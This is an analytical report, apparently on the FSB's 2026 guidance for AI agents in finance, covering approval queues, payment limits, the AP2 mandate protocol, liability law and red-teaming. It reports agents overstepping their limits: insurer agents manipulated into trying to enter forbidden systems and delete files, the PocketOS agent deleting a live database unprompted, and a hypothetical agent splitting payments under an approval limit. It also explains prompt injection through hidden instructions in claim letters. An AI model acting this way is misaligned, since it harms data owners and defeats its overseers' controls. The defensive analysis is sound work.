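Research on automation bias gives reasons to worry about this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data using suggestions labelled as AI-generated. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. A fraud analyst is in a similar position, because approving a rule may take one click while rejecting it means writing an explanation or a better rule.

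Expertise only partly protects people from wrong AI suggestions. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms with AI suggestions, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

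Other findings are more reassuring. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias tested specialists on tasks from their own field, and when other studies of that kind did find bias, it was much weaker. Fraud analysts are specialists doing their own job, so they may do better than the average volunteer. But the radiologists were also specialists. The survey's explanation is that people review carelessly when they have no incentive to be careful, which could also apply to an analyst whose manager counts only how many rules go live.

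People also reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. In a fraud team, this would leave good rules waiting in a queue while thefts continue. In a medical study by Gaube and colleagues, also summarised in *Source-Dependent Deference*, bad advice made doctors less accurate whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human. A bank that replaced the agent with a confident colleague would therefore still need someone to check the rules.

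None of these studies tested fraud analysts, and the size of the bias varies with the task, the interface and how far people must answer for their decisions, so the studies do not show how often an analyst will approve a bad rule. Even so, their results make it unsafe to assume that an approval step works because trained people carry it out.

### How a bank could tell that reviewers had stopped checking

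The FSB recommends tracking when people override AI, but neither it nor CommBank reports how many of this agent's rules the analysts have rejected or changed. A low number could mean that the analysts review the rules carelessly or that the agent writes good ones.

A manager can learn more from how the rate of edits changes over time. If analysts used to narrow one draft rule in five and now narrow one in 50, either the agent has improved or the analysts have stopped reading the drafts. If the agent has improved, the bank should withdraw fewer rules after approval and receive fewer complaints from honest customers. If withdrawals hold steady or rise, and the trial on past payments had already shown the problem with those rules, the analysts are probably approving rules without checking them.

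The time taken to implement a rule is another clue, though a weaker one. According to CommBank's article, work with the agent has cut it from days to minutes. If those minutes cover only installing a rule that someone has already approved, the speed is no concern. If they include the review, analysts have little time to examine a trial of the rule on past payments. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that time pressure made people rely more on automation in some studies and less in others.

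Planting flawed rules in the queue remains the most direct check, and a small number is enough. If analysts caught all of 30 planted rules, the bank could be about 95% confident that they miss fewer than one in ten flaws of that kind. The planted flaws have to resemble the agent's real mistakes, because an analyst who spots a rule that blocks every payment in Sydney may still miss one that wrongly holds casual workers' wages.

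A bank can also ask analysts to decide before they see the agent's answer. The analyst would look at the suspicious payments, note which ones to stop, and only then open the proposed rule. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) lists this among the methods that reduce over-reliance. It also lets the bank count the cases in which an analyst had the right answer and gave it up for the agent's wrong one. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes a measure of automation bias based on these cases. Having analysts decide first on every rule would use up much of the time the agent saves, but one rule in 20 might be enough to show a trend.

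It would also keep analysts in practice. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the October guidance lists workforce deskilling among the risks of AI. An analyst who hasn't written a rule from scratch in two years may review a draft as diligently as ever and still miss its errors.

Asking the agent to explain itself is a less dependable remedy. *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the output is easier than doing the task alone. A table of the payments the rule would have stopped last month gives the analyst something to check, whereas a fluent paragraph about why a pattern looks criminal may simply persuade them.

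### The hypothetical agents that act for themselves

In the two invented examples in the annexes to the FSB's June draft, by contrast, agents carry out simple operational tasks without anyone approving each one, and staff review a sample of the work afterwards.

This is tolerable because of the work the agents are given. The firm in Annex 2 bars its agent from any financial transaction until the firm has done more testing. The firm in Annex 3 likewise keeps its agents away from accounts, customers and compliance work. Commonwealth Bank's agent does far more important work than the agents at either firm, but it has less freedom to act.

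Sampling is a much weaker check than approval, and it catches frequent faults better than rare ones. Suppose an operations agent completes 400 tasks a day and staff review 20 of them at random. If a fault spoils one task in 50, staff have about a 33% chance of seeing it on the first day and an 87% chance within five days. If the agent does something disastrous once, staff have a 5% chance of picking that task, and they would see it only after the damage was done. A firm can therefore use sampling to judge whether an agent is generally reliable, but it has to prevent disasters by restricting what the agent can access.

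The restriction in Annex 2 is also temporary, and the FSB does not say what result should lift it. If an agent tidies internal records without fault for six months, staff still learn little about what it would do with access to payments, where fraudsters have a reason to manipulate it. A cautious firm could first let the agent propose payments for people to approve, as the fraud agent proposes rules. The firm could then compare the proposals with its staff's decisions, which would give it some relevant evidence before it let the agent make payments.

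## AI agents that make payments

In June, the FSB suggested three controls for agents that execute transactions, especially with customers' money. A firm could require approval by one person, or authorisation by two, for transactions above a certain value. It could restrict the agent's direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to execute the payment. It could also keep an audit trail of the agent's transactions.

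A value limit adds little if a person has to execute every payment. The FSB does not explain how the controls fit together, but the restriction on access suits an agent that only proposes payments, and the value limit suits one that can send small payments itself. As a middle option, the agent could queue its payments, and a person could check the list and the total once an hour before releasing them.

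An audit trail helps a firm correct wrong payments, though it doesn't prevent them. If a supplier reports being paid twice, staff can use the trail to find every other payment the agent made from the same faulty file. In *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026), the law firm Ashfords advises providers to keep records of the user's instruction and the permissions in force, as well as a log of the agent's steps.

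### Why an approval limit is not enough

In a hypothetical example, a payments firm uses an agent to pay suppliers on behalf of its business customers. The agent makes 20,000 payments a day, around the clock, worth £16 million in total. Staff must approve any payment above £10,000, which applies to 2% of payments, or 400 a day. At three minutes each, these reviews take 20 staff-hours a day, or 40 if two people have to authorise each payment.

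If the agent misreads a file and sends 500 mistaken payments of £9,900 each, the firm loses £4.95 million. Nobody has approved the payments, because each was £100 below the approval limit.

Lowering the limit to £1,000 would have caught all 500 payments, but staff would have to review the 15% of the agent's payments that exceed £1,000. That is 3,000 payments a day, which would take 150 hours, or the full working day of about 20 people. Reviewers are also unlikely to read each payment carefully when there are so many and most are correct. The lower limit would still miss 5,000 mistaken payments of £990 each, which add up to £4.95 million.

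Errors may fall just below the limit because of the limit itself. A fraudster who knows the limit will stay under it. If the firm judges an agent by how quickly it pays invoices, the agent might also learn to split a £29,700 bill into three payments of £9,900, because these go through without waiting for a person's approval.

The firm therefore needs limits that apply to many payments together, starting with a cap on their total value. An hourly cap works much better than a daily one. A daily cap of £24 million, 50% above the usual total, would not stop the 500 payments, which bring the day's total to only £20.95 million. The agent normally sends about £670,000 an hour, so if the 500 payments all went out in one hour, they would push that hour's total above £5.6 million. A cap of £1.5 million an hour would halt the agent well before that.

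Many small payments can stay under a value cap. If the agent sent 50,000 mistaken payments of £10 in an hour, they would add £500,000, and the hourly total would stay below £1.5 million. But the agent would be sending more than 800 payments a minute instead of its usual 14, so a limit of 30 payments a minute would stop it almost at once.

Neither limit would catch losses that build up slowly. Suppose the agent sends £9,900 to the same wrong account once an hour. The hourly total and the speed barely change, yet the firm loses £237,600 a day. To prevent this, the firm needs a limit on recipients, such as a list of approved accounts that the agent cannot edit, or a daily cap of £20,000 on each new account, which would block the third payment.

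Even together, these limits would not stop an agent from paying a few approved suppliers twice. To prevent that, the payment system would have to reject a second payment against the same invoice number. Limits also stop legitimate payments, for instance at the end of the month, when many invoices fall due, and late payment may harm a supplier. The firm can reduce this problem by basing its caps on its busiest days and having someone on duty who can raise them.

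The only payment control the FSB lists is a limit on the value of a transaction. The FSB does not present the list as complete, and its general advice on setting boundaries for agents allows for the other controls. But a firm that adopted only that limit would be exposed to the £4.95 million loss.

### How a customer's permission becomes a record

The firm in the example can count its own agent's payments. A customer's agent is harder to supervise because its payments pass through several companies, none of which saw what the customer asked for. A bank, for instance, may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

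The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an attempt to solve this. Google maintained the protocol until April 2026, when it donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops standards for signing in securely. AP2 stores the customer's permission in "mandates", digital records that carry a cryptographic signature, so that anyone who receives one can tell who signed it and whether someone has altered it since. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a purchase that the agent makes while the customer is away works as follows:

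1. The customer tells the agent what to buy. The agent turns the request into a draft permission with limits, such as one shop and a maximum price.
2. A "trusted surface" shows the draft to the customer and obtains a signature. This is a screen that runs on ordinary fixed code, with no language model involved, so the agent can't change what the customer sees. The signed permission is an "open" mandate, because it does not yet refer to a particular purchase. It names the agent's own cryptographic key, which prevents another agent from using it.
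3. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs the contents and price.
4. The agent signs two "closed" mandates for that exact basket, one for the purchase and one for the payment. Each contains a hash of the basket, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed an item or the price.
5. The company that holds the customer's card details checks the payment mandate against the customer's limits and, if it passes, releases a payment credential. The shop checks the purchase mandate in the same way. The shop's payment processor checks that the credential is for this basket.
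6. The shop and the processor issue signed receipts, which the parties can combine with the mandates as evidence in a dispute.

If the customer is present, they approve the final basket themselves, and nobody has to check it against limits set earlier.

A worked example in AP2's *Payment Mandate* has a $200 limit, one permitted shop and an expiry time one hour after the customer gives permission. The agent signs a $199 payment 13 seconds into that hour. The customer has no realistic chance to intervene in that time, so protection against unwanted payments depends on the limits.

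AP2 covers most of the limits that the hypothetical payments firm needed. A customer can set a range for each payment, a total budget for repeated payments, and how often, to whom and between which dates the agent may pay. The companies in the chain must check these limits with fixed code, even if they use language models for other tasks.

The budget is the hardest limit to enforce because someone has to keep a running total. Suppose a customer allows an agent to spend $1,000 in total, using either of two cards from different banks. If each bank counts only the payments on its own card, the agent could spend $2,000. EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, published a draft framework in September that addresses this problem. As PYMNTS reported in *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments*, a shared service could track whether a permission is still active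 and give the companies involved a common reference for cumulative spending limits.

The documentation is also inconsistent about units. It defines the limit on a single payment in cents, but one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50, which only makes sense in dollars. A company that read 20,000 cents as 20,000 dollars would let an agent spend 100 times too much. Such mistakes are common in new specifications and easy to fix, but the cryptographic checks would not detect a wrong limit.

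The more lasting weakness is in the first step, where the agent drafts the permission. If it has misunderstood the customer, the mistake is in the record from the start. Someone who asks for a refundable ticket may sign a permission that mentions only the route and a price. Every later check will succeed, and the signed record will show that the customer agreed. AP2 protects customers from an agent that breaks the limits, but it relies on them to check that the limits are right by reading what they sign.

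### Visa, Mastercard and how far the schemes are in use

The card networks have built similar systems. Mastercard developed its version, Verifiable Intent, with Google and in March 2026 published the specification and sample code for anyone to use. A technical draft by Borthwick lists its limits, which closely match AP2's and include permitted shops and items, payees, amounts, budgets and recurring payments.

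Visa has put more of its approach into the rules that companies on its network must follow. Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026) summarises the 24 October edition of those rules. Before an agent's provider stores a card or acts on instructions, it must obtain the cardholder's consent and verify their identity. The instructions must have an expiry date, and the agent may use only criteria that the cardholder has set. The agent pays with a token, a substitute for the card number. The provider must keep confirmation of the order available for at least 120 days. Chargeflow sells software for fighting payment disputes, so it has a reason to stress the risk to shops, but its summary cites the rules section by section.

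Payments by AI agents are still at an early stage. The AP2 specification is in development. Visa reported hundreds of real purchases by agents in controlled pilots in December 2025, according to Chargeflow. In April it was working with partners including AWS to test a service that connects businesses to several agent payment systems (Visa, 2026). By July, Visa (2026) had announced live purchases on participating shops' own websites in Europe. Mastercard expanded its Agent Pay programme in September and is testing a score in the United States that estimates whether an agent started a payment. These announcements show that the technology works with real cards and shops, but they are poor evidence of how many people use it.

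The largest consumer launch so far, OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, is also cautious. OpenAI introduced it on 13 November with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, for US subscribers to its Pro plan. Users approve each payment with a biometric check such as a face scan, which in the FSB's terms keeps a human in the loop. OpenAI plans to add the more difficult systems of spending limits and pre-approved purchases, but has given no date. Customers may not be eager for them, since Mastercard reports that only one in ten people are willing to let an agent complete a purchase autonomously.

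### Who bears the loss in the United States

Suppose a customer in the United States tells an agent to spend up to $200 from a bank account, and the agent spends $2,000. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, which implements it, cover transfers from consumers' accounts, including debit card payments. They limit a consumer's loss from an unauthorised transfer to $50 if the consumer reports it within two business days, and to $500 after that. If the consumer misses a 60-day deadline after receiving a statement, their liability for later transfers is unlimited.

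The customer gets this protection only if the transfer counts as "unauthorised". The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer initiates without actual authority and from which the consumer receives no benefit. It excludes transfers by a person the consumer gave the "access device" to, until the consumer tells the bank that this person may no longer use it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) defines an access device as a card, code or other means of access to the account.

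The law firm Goodwin considers it largely settled whether the customer or the bank bears the loss. In *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), it argues that customers who give their credentials to a third party, human or AI, are responsible for what that party does with them, even if it goes beyond what they intended, unless the customer has told the bank to stop accepting the agent or the bank has breached its own security procedures. On this reading, a customer whose agent spent $2,000 without their approval would bear the whole loss. If a thief had stolen the card and spent the same amount, a customer who reported it promptly would lose $50.

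The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA), which represents US retail banks, is less sure. It concluded in a 2026 white paper that the existing rules have an "uncertain application" to payments by agents. One doubt is whether software counts as a "person", but this is probably the weaker one, because Regulation E's definition includes organisations and a company usually runs the agent. The customer has a better argument under new payment schemes such as AP2, where the customer never gives the agent a card number and the agent receives a credential only for a purchase within the limits. A customer who set a $200 limit could argue that they gave the agent access to only that amount. The CFPB does not appear to have issued any rule or guidance on the point, as Chargeflow found in November.

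A different law covers credit cards and caps the cardholder's loss from unauthorised use at $50. But use is authorised if the agent had "apparent authority", meaning that others reasonably believed the cardholder had given it permission. It is just as unclear how this applies to an AI agent.

Banks and card networks are trying to make customers responsible for what their AI agents do. Wells Fargo has told customers that they are responsible for what their agents do with their money, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026). Visa's October rules make the cardholder responsible for any action by an agent's provider, though they add no new procedure for disputes. A bank cannot use a contract to take away a consumer's rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, so such terms matter most where the Act already leaves the loss with the customer.

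A customer who cannot recover the money from the bank may still have a claim against the company that provides the agent. Goodwin sees the greater legal risk in such claims. New federal legislation seems unlikely to resolve that risk soon. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said in September that this was not the time for new laws on AI agents, but he warned companies against using agents to shield themselves from blame.

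### Who bears the loss in the United Kingdom

Under the UK's *Payment Services Regulations 2017*, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, or to a series of payments that includes it, in the way the payer and the provider agreed. If the payer did not, regulation 76 requires the provider to refund the money. The main exceptions are for payers who acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. A record that someone used the payer's credentials does not necessarily prove consent, although larger businesses can agree with their provider to give up that protection.

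Some cases are fairly clear. If a bank's own agent takes money from a customer who never agreed to the payment, the bank must refund it and try to recover the money from the recipient. If a customer sets a £200 limit and the bank agrees to apply it, a £2,000 payment falls outside the customer's consent, so the customer has a strong claim to a refund.

The hard cases are those where an agent stays within the limits but still gets the payment wrong. Ashfords describes an agent that pays a genuine invoice twice after misreading an update. Suppose the customer had told it to pay every invoice that matched an approved order. The customer would say they had agreed to pay each invoice once, while the bank would say that both payments met the conditions it had been given and that it could not have known about the misread update. The regulations do not resolve this dispute. Ashfords points out that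 charging customers for every such error would make agents hard to trust, while charging providers for all of them could make useful services too expensive.

Precise limits reduce the number of these disputes. A permission to pay "each invoice number once, up to £5,000, to suppliers on this list" makes the duplicate payment plainly unauthorised, and the bank can block it automatically if it receives the invoice number with the payment. A permission to "keep the suppliers paid" leaves it unclear whether the duplicate is authorised and gives the bank no specific rule for blocking it.

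HM Treasury noted in *Modernising Payment Services Regulation* (2026), published in July, that the existing regulations predate AI and may not fully accommodate payments by agents. It asked whether the provisions on consent, authentication and liability for unauthorised payments need updating. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises payment firms, had promised in March to consider whether agents require new rules (Payment Expert, 2026). Authentication is a particular problem because the current identity checks were designed for payments that people start themselves, as Pinsent Masons notes. The Treasury has committed to removing the requirements for these checks from the regulations so that the FCA can write more flexible ones.

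The consultation closed on 6 October, and the Treasury had published no response by mid-November. Until the Treasury acts, UK banks that accept payments from customers' AI agents cannot be sure which of the agents' mistakes they will have to refund.

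## An insurer's tests of its own AI agents

The October guidance includes a case study of a large life insurance company that tested its AI agents for weaknesses. DIGIT reported that testers could manipulate the agents into trying to access systems the agents were not authorized to use, and that one agent tried to delete data files. DIGIT's article does not give the number of attempts or successes, so it does not establish how easily the agents could be manipulated. It also omits which models the agents used and what the insurer changed afterwards.

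The agents' attempts matter because an agent that tries to open a forbidden system has already failed in one respect, by pursuing an aim its owner never gave it. Any harm then depends on whether the other system accepts the agent's login.

Suppose a life insurer uses an agent to prepare death claims. The agent reads the claim form, the death certificate and any letters from relatives. It looks up the policy, then writes a recommendation for a claims handler, who decides whether to pay.

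### Why an agent can mistake data for instructions

An older claims program keeps commands separate from data. Its programmers wrote the commands in advance, and the program only stores or displays a relative's letter. Nothing in the letter can become a command unless the programmers made a mistake, and they know how to fix that kind of mistake.

A language model has no such separation. It receives one long text, called its context, and uses all of it to work out what to do next. *Hidden Trust Boundaries in Agentic AI* (2026), a set of training slides from Privacy Security Academy, lists standing instructions, data and the agent's memory among the things that go into the context. The context is often large, noisy and ambiguous. The claims agent's context would include the insurer's rules, the handler's request, the full text of the letter and perhaps notes from earlier claims.

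Developers can mark where the letter begins and ends, and train the model to give the insurer's rules priority over anything in the letter. This makes the model more likely to follow the rules but doesn't guarantee that it will. The agent also can't ignore the letter, because it is supposed to act on the date of death given there. A hidden instruction reaches the model in the same form as that date, and the model may act on both.

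Prompt injection exploits this weakness. The FSB's June draft lists it alongside jailbreaking, in which a user writes prompts that get around a model's safety features. Jailbreaking requires access to the agent, but anyone whose documents the agent reads can hide an instruction in one. For a life insurer, that includes claimants, doctors, funeral directors and the owners of any website the agent consults.

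The insurer can't solve the problem by removing every instruction from incoming letters, because honest letters are full of them. For example, the agent should record "Please pay the money into my sister's account" for the handler but not carry it out. Distinguishing requests to record from instructions to follow depends on who is entitled to ask for what, and the model can get that wrong.

In a paper on securing agents, the actuarial consultancy Milliman similarly says that attacks arrive as ordinary language. Its claim that traditional controls catch none of them goes too far. A virus scanner would find nothing wrong with the letter, but if the letter leads the claims agent to try to open the payroll system, an ordinary access check can still block the agent.

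An agent can also go wrong without being attacked. Privacy Security Academy classifies confusion about the task and its constraints as normal behaviour for a language model.

### How access determines the damage

One such mistake destroyed a company's data in April 2026. The startup PocketOS was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to the founder, as reported by ITPro, the agent was supposed to be doing routine work in a test environment when it came across a login credential that did not match. It tried to fix the problem on its own initiative. It used an API token, which works like a password for software, to send a single command to Railway, the company's infrastructure provider. Within nine seconds, the command had deleted the live database and all the backups stored with it.

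Nobody had manipulated this agent, but its token let it do what the insurer's agent had only tried to do. Giskard (2026) blames credentials with too many privileges, the unpredictability of the agent's reasoning, and the lack of a confirmation step at the provider. Giskard sells testing for AI systems, but its diagnosis fits the founder's account. The command would have failed if the token had worked only in the test environment. A confirmation step might also have stopped it, provided the agent could not confirm the command itself. Human monitoring would have been almost useless, because nobody can read an alert, understand it and halt an agent within nine seconds.

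The same reasoning applies to stolen data. Suppose the life insurer has two million customers and a hidden instruction makes the claims agent send out everything it can read. If the agent can search the whole customer database, the attacker may get every customer's details. Switching to a model that is ten times harder to mislead would make the theft ten times less likely on each attempt, while letting the agent open only the file for the current claim would cut the largest theft from two million customers' details to one customer's.

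A model that better resists manipulation is still worth having, because a single claim file may contain medical records and bank details, and an attacker can send more than one letter. But the insurer directly controls what the agent can access, while the model's resistance depends mostly on the company that trained it.

Deletion is a particular danger for life insurers because they keep policies for decades. If an agent deleted the record of a policy sold in 1990, the insurer might not discover the loss until a widow made a claim. By then it might have overwritten any backup of the record. An agent that prepares claims has no reason to delete anything, so the insurer can withhold that permission without hindering the agent's work.

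### Testing the whole system

ZwillGen's *When Red-Teaming Agentic AI, the System Can Help Red-Team Itself* (2026) argues that red-teaming agents that hold credentials and act across connected systems takes more than what many people picture, which is typing prompts into a chat window until the model produces something it shouldn't. The law firm compares testing an agent to a security assessment of everything the agent can access, with the complication that the agent may help devise the attack on its own environment.

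For the claims agent, a tester would put a misleading document into a made-up claim and then track what happened in every connected system. The agent's final answer is a poor guide because it might write a good claim summary after trying to open the payroll database, and only the payroll system's records would show the attempt. Both failures that DIGIT describes likewise concern what the agents did rather than what they wrote.

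The June draft calls for AI to be tested by people who are independent of its developers. Developers tend to try the attacks they have already thought of and defended against. Milliman built its own agent and brought in an outside security company, DeepKeep, to attack it. DeepKeep also sells protection for AI systems, so it gains when a test finds problems. That is a reason to ask for the details of each successful attack, so that the agent's owner can repeat it.

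Testers also have to contain the agent. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that advanced models had taken unauthorised actions against outside systems during security evaluations at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute. An insurer should therefore test with copies of its files and credentials that work only in the test environment, and should block any route from that environment to the internet. The incidents are also a reason to doubt that greater capability alone will keep a model within its limits. They don't show how often advanced models act this way, or whether an attacker could manipulate them more easily than older ones.

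### What a success rate means

When a supplier reports that attacks on its agent succeed 1% of the time, an insurer needs to know what the supplier counted as a success. The figure might include every attack that made the agent try to do something harmful, or only those that caused real damage. If an attack made the agent try to delete files but the agent lacked permission, the attack would count as a success only on the first measure. That measure is more useful for judging the model, while the second is better for judging the insurer's whole system, including the agent's permissions.

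The supplier should also report how much ordinary work the agent completed during the test, because an agent that refused every claim containing a letter would be hard to manipulate through letters but useless to the claims department.

Even a low success rate per letter offers little protection against a persistent fraudster. If each letter has an independent 1% chance of misleading the agent, a fraudster who sends 200 has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). In practice the attempts are not independent, so the chance could be lower if the fraudster keeps resending a failed letter, or higher if they learn from each failure.

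Testers need to try each attack more than once because an agent can respond differently to the same document on different days. If an attack works one time in 20, a single trial will miss it 95% of the time. Ten trials have a 40% chance of exposing it, and about 60 trials have a 95% chance.

### Why a clean result proves little

An insurer's tests can reveal weaknesses in an agent but can't prove that there are none. If testers make 1,000 attempts to attack the agent and all fail, they can be 95% confident that attacks of that kind succeed less than 0.3% of the time. But at a rate of 0.3%, a fraudster who made 500 attempts would still have about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

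That confidence also applies only to attacks like the ones the testers tried, and real attackers look for ones the testers missed. The June draft notes that small changes in the wording of a prompt can greatly change a language model's output. An agent that resists one version of an attack may therefore fail to resist another that a person would consider almost identical.

A clean test result can go out of date, as can the certificates that some banks give their agents, because it applies to one combination of model, instructions, tools and permissions. If the supplier updates the model, the new version may resist some attacks better and others worse. The FSB warns that performance can degrade when a model's version changes, and that reverting may be difficult or impossible. Some large banks check suppliers' release notes for new AI features they have not approved.

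Changes on the insurer's side matter just as much. Suppose testers find that a letter can lead the claims agent to gather details from other files, but the insurer accepts the risk because the agent has no way to send them anywhere. Six months later, another team gives the agent an email account so that it can ask relatives for missing documents. The old weakness can now cause a data breach, even though the model is the same. The agent's memory also changes, and an agent that passed its tests with no notes may behave differently once it has notes on thousands of claims.

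The insurer can save every attack that has ever worked and rerun them all after each change. Once automated, this takes little effort and shows whether an old weakness has returned, but people still have to invent new attacks to find new weaknesses.

A failed test is more useful than a passed one because it shows the insurer what to fix. If a misleading document prompts an agent to try to enter a system it doesn't need for its work, a filter trained on that document may stop the same attack and similar ones. Removing the agent's access to the system also stops attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Testers should therefore list every system the agent tried to enter and check whether it would have succeeded and whether it needs that access for its work.

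### Which guardrails still hold

A firm can sort its guardrails by asking what each would do if the agent were already working for an attacker.

| Guardrail | Effect once the agent is misled |
|---|---|
| Instruction to stay out of other systems | The agent may ignore it |
| Approval that the agent has to request | The agent may not ask |
| Approval that another system enforces | The action waits for a person, who may still approve it by mistake |
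| Access rights checked by another system | The system refuses anything outside those rights |
| AI filter or monitor | It may catch the problem, or the same text may mislead it |
| Backups the agent cannot reach | Staff can restore deleted files |
| Logs the agent cannot edit | Staff can find out what happened afterwards |

Approval appears twice because it can work in two very different ways, and the risk-based approval triggers in the October guidance could take either form. A trigger that is only a line in the agent's instructions depends on the agent to recognise a risky action and stop, and a misled agent may do neither. The trigger is much stronger if the records system holds every deletion until a member of staff approves it under their own login.

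Even then, the approver may rely on the agent's explanation. A misled agent could describe deleting live policy records as removing duplicates. The approval screen should therefore show the affected records directly from the database, and either place the agent's summary below them or leave it out.

Access rights cannot stop an agent from misusing the access it needs. The claims agent has to recommend payments, so a forged letter might lead it to recommend paying a false claim without breaking any limit. To reduce this risk, the insurer could split the work between two models. The first would read the letters but have no tools, and could pass on only a few fixed items, such as a policy number and a date of death. The second would use those items to look up the policy and would never see the letters. A hidden instruction does not fit in a date field, so it would not reach the model that can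 act. A false date of death could still get through, so the insurer would have to check the date against the official register of deaths.

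## From the June draft to the October 2026 guidance

The Financial Stability Board published more than 120 responses to its June draft. They came from trade associations such as UK Finance and the Institute of International Finance, large banks including JPMorgan Chase and UBS, a few small American lenders, dozens of technology and consulting firms, and 17 individuals. Better Markets and Finance Watch, which campaign for stricter financial regulation in the United States and Europe, also responded.

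The FSB had asked respondents whether the practices were clear, comprehensive and flexible enough to cope with newer types of AI. These aims are in tension for AI agents, because precise controls are easy to check but may soon go out of date, while broad principles last longer but give firms less help.

### Flexible principles or checkable controls

The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA) represents large banks and other capital markets firms. In a letter dated 21 July, GFMA (2026) asked for a principles-based, proportionate and technology-neutral approach, and did not want the practices or case studies to become prescriptive. Technology-neutral guidance sets the same expectations for a firm whatever kind of software it uses. The FSB had already endorsed proportionate and technology-neutral approaches in the June draft, so the association was partly asking it to be consistent.

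This position is reasonable because specific advice may not suit every agent. If the FSB had advised staff to approve every call an agent makes to another system, the advice would have worked for an agent that makes five calls per task but been impractical for one that makes 300. Examiners could also treat case studies as requirements. After reading the FSB's description of large banks that keep their AI inventories in dedicated software, an examiner might ask a 40-person lender why it uses a spreadsheet.

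Broad principles are a problem because a bank can claim that almost any arrangement meets them. The FSB's tenth practice calls for "appropriate and effective" human oversight. A bank could use those words to describe a manager glancing at a chart of agent activity once a week, and an examiner would have no agreed way to show that the description was wrong.

Stephen T, an individual respondent, praised the structure of the 12 practices but proposed five additions for agents, each meant to turn an aspiration into a control that an examiner could check. One was a tested way to deactivate material or high-risk agents, in response to the FSB's warning that people may find it difficult or impossible to override an agent's actions or repair the damage.

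Suppose a lender uses an agent to deal with borrowers who have missed payments. The agent reads a borrower's message, checks the account and offers to postpone some of the debt. When the lender tests its kill switch, the agent stops reading new messages, but 35 offers already waiting in the email system still go out, and a second agent that updates credit records keeps running under its own login. Before the test, the lender could truthfully have told an examiner that it had a kill switch, even though the switch would not have stopped the waiting offers or the second agent.

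Other respondents wanted better evidence of what AI had done. Andrew J. Devin proposed that firms keep proof of individual decisions wherever they rely on AI for something material, such as granting credit, handling a claim, executing a trade or deciding whether a customer has complied with a rule. Everyday productivity tools would not face the same requirement. Certavixx Technologies welcomed what the FSB had written about agents and the limits of human oversight at scale, but thought it had given too little weight to "demonstrability risk", which seems to mean the risk that a firm supervises its AI well but cannot prove it. Another respondent asked for high-risk agents to be retested after every material change to the model, prompt, tools or permissions, and subjected to automated attacks between those tests.

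Some of the companies that responded could sell banks the means to produce such evidence, which is a reason to examine closely the cost of what they ask for. Devin's proposal partly addresses this concern because it would not tie firms to a particular vendor or technical design.

The two camps are also closer than they look. GFMA objected to prescribed methods, while Devin wanted firms to be able to show a result using methods they chose themselves. The FSB could meet much of what both wanted by stating what a firm should be able to demonstrate about an agent and letting the firm work out how. They do disagree about whether agents need separate expectations, and on that question the FSB decided against strict neutrality.

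### What the FSB changed

The final text keeps the draft's 12 practices, as DIGIT's list shows, and still has none that deals only with agents. The FSB changed the advice under the practices.

| Subject | June draft | October guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity of oversight | Suited to a use case's materiality, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability | More intensive in higher-risk use cases |
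| Human approval | Checkpoints for high-risk actions and for steps outside the agent's original scope | Clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval |
| Comparison with staff | Adapt human resources controls so as to treat agents as "synthetic employees" | Recognise that agents do not reason like humans |
| Documentation, transparency and suppliers | Inventories, logs, disclosure and contract terms | Additional considerations on all three |

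The October wording on oversight, approval and staff comes from the Reuters report in The Express Tribune, and DIGIT reported the additions on documentation, transparency and suppliers.

The June draft advised firms to match oversight to risk, but it also described human-in-command oversight, in which nobody reviews individual decisions, as aimed at highly autonomous systems such as agents. A firm with a risky, highly autonomous agent could therefore find support in the draft for supervising it closely or for leaving its individual decisions unreviewed. The October wording favours close supervision.

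The change on approval mostly adds precision. Under the June wording, the lender could write in its policy that the agent needs approval for "high-risk offers" and leave somebody to decide later which offers count. A clear trigger is a condition that the lender defines beforehand, such as any offer to postpone payments for more than three months.

A risk-based trigger can depend on something other than money. If the agent wrongly postpones one £200 payment, the lender can correct the account and has lost very little. But if it wrongly reports a default to a credit agency, the borrower may struggle to rent a flat or get a mortgage until somebody corrects the record. The lender should require approval for every default report, however small the debt, and could let the agent postpone small payments by itself.

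Some triggers are much more dependable than others. The length of a postponement, the size of the debt and the existence of an open complaint are all recorded in the lender's systems, so ordinary code can check them. The lender may also want a person to take over when a borrower mentions an illness or a death in the family, but that trigger works only if the agent recognizes such a message. If 20 borrowers a day send one and the agent misses one in ten, two of them will get an automatic offer. A simple search for words like "hospital" and "funeral" would catch some of the missed messages but would also raise a few false alarms.

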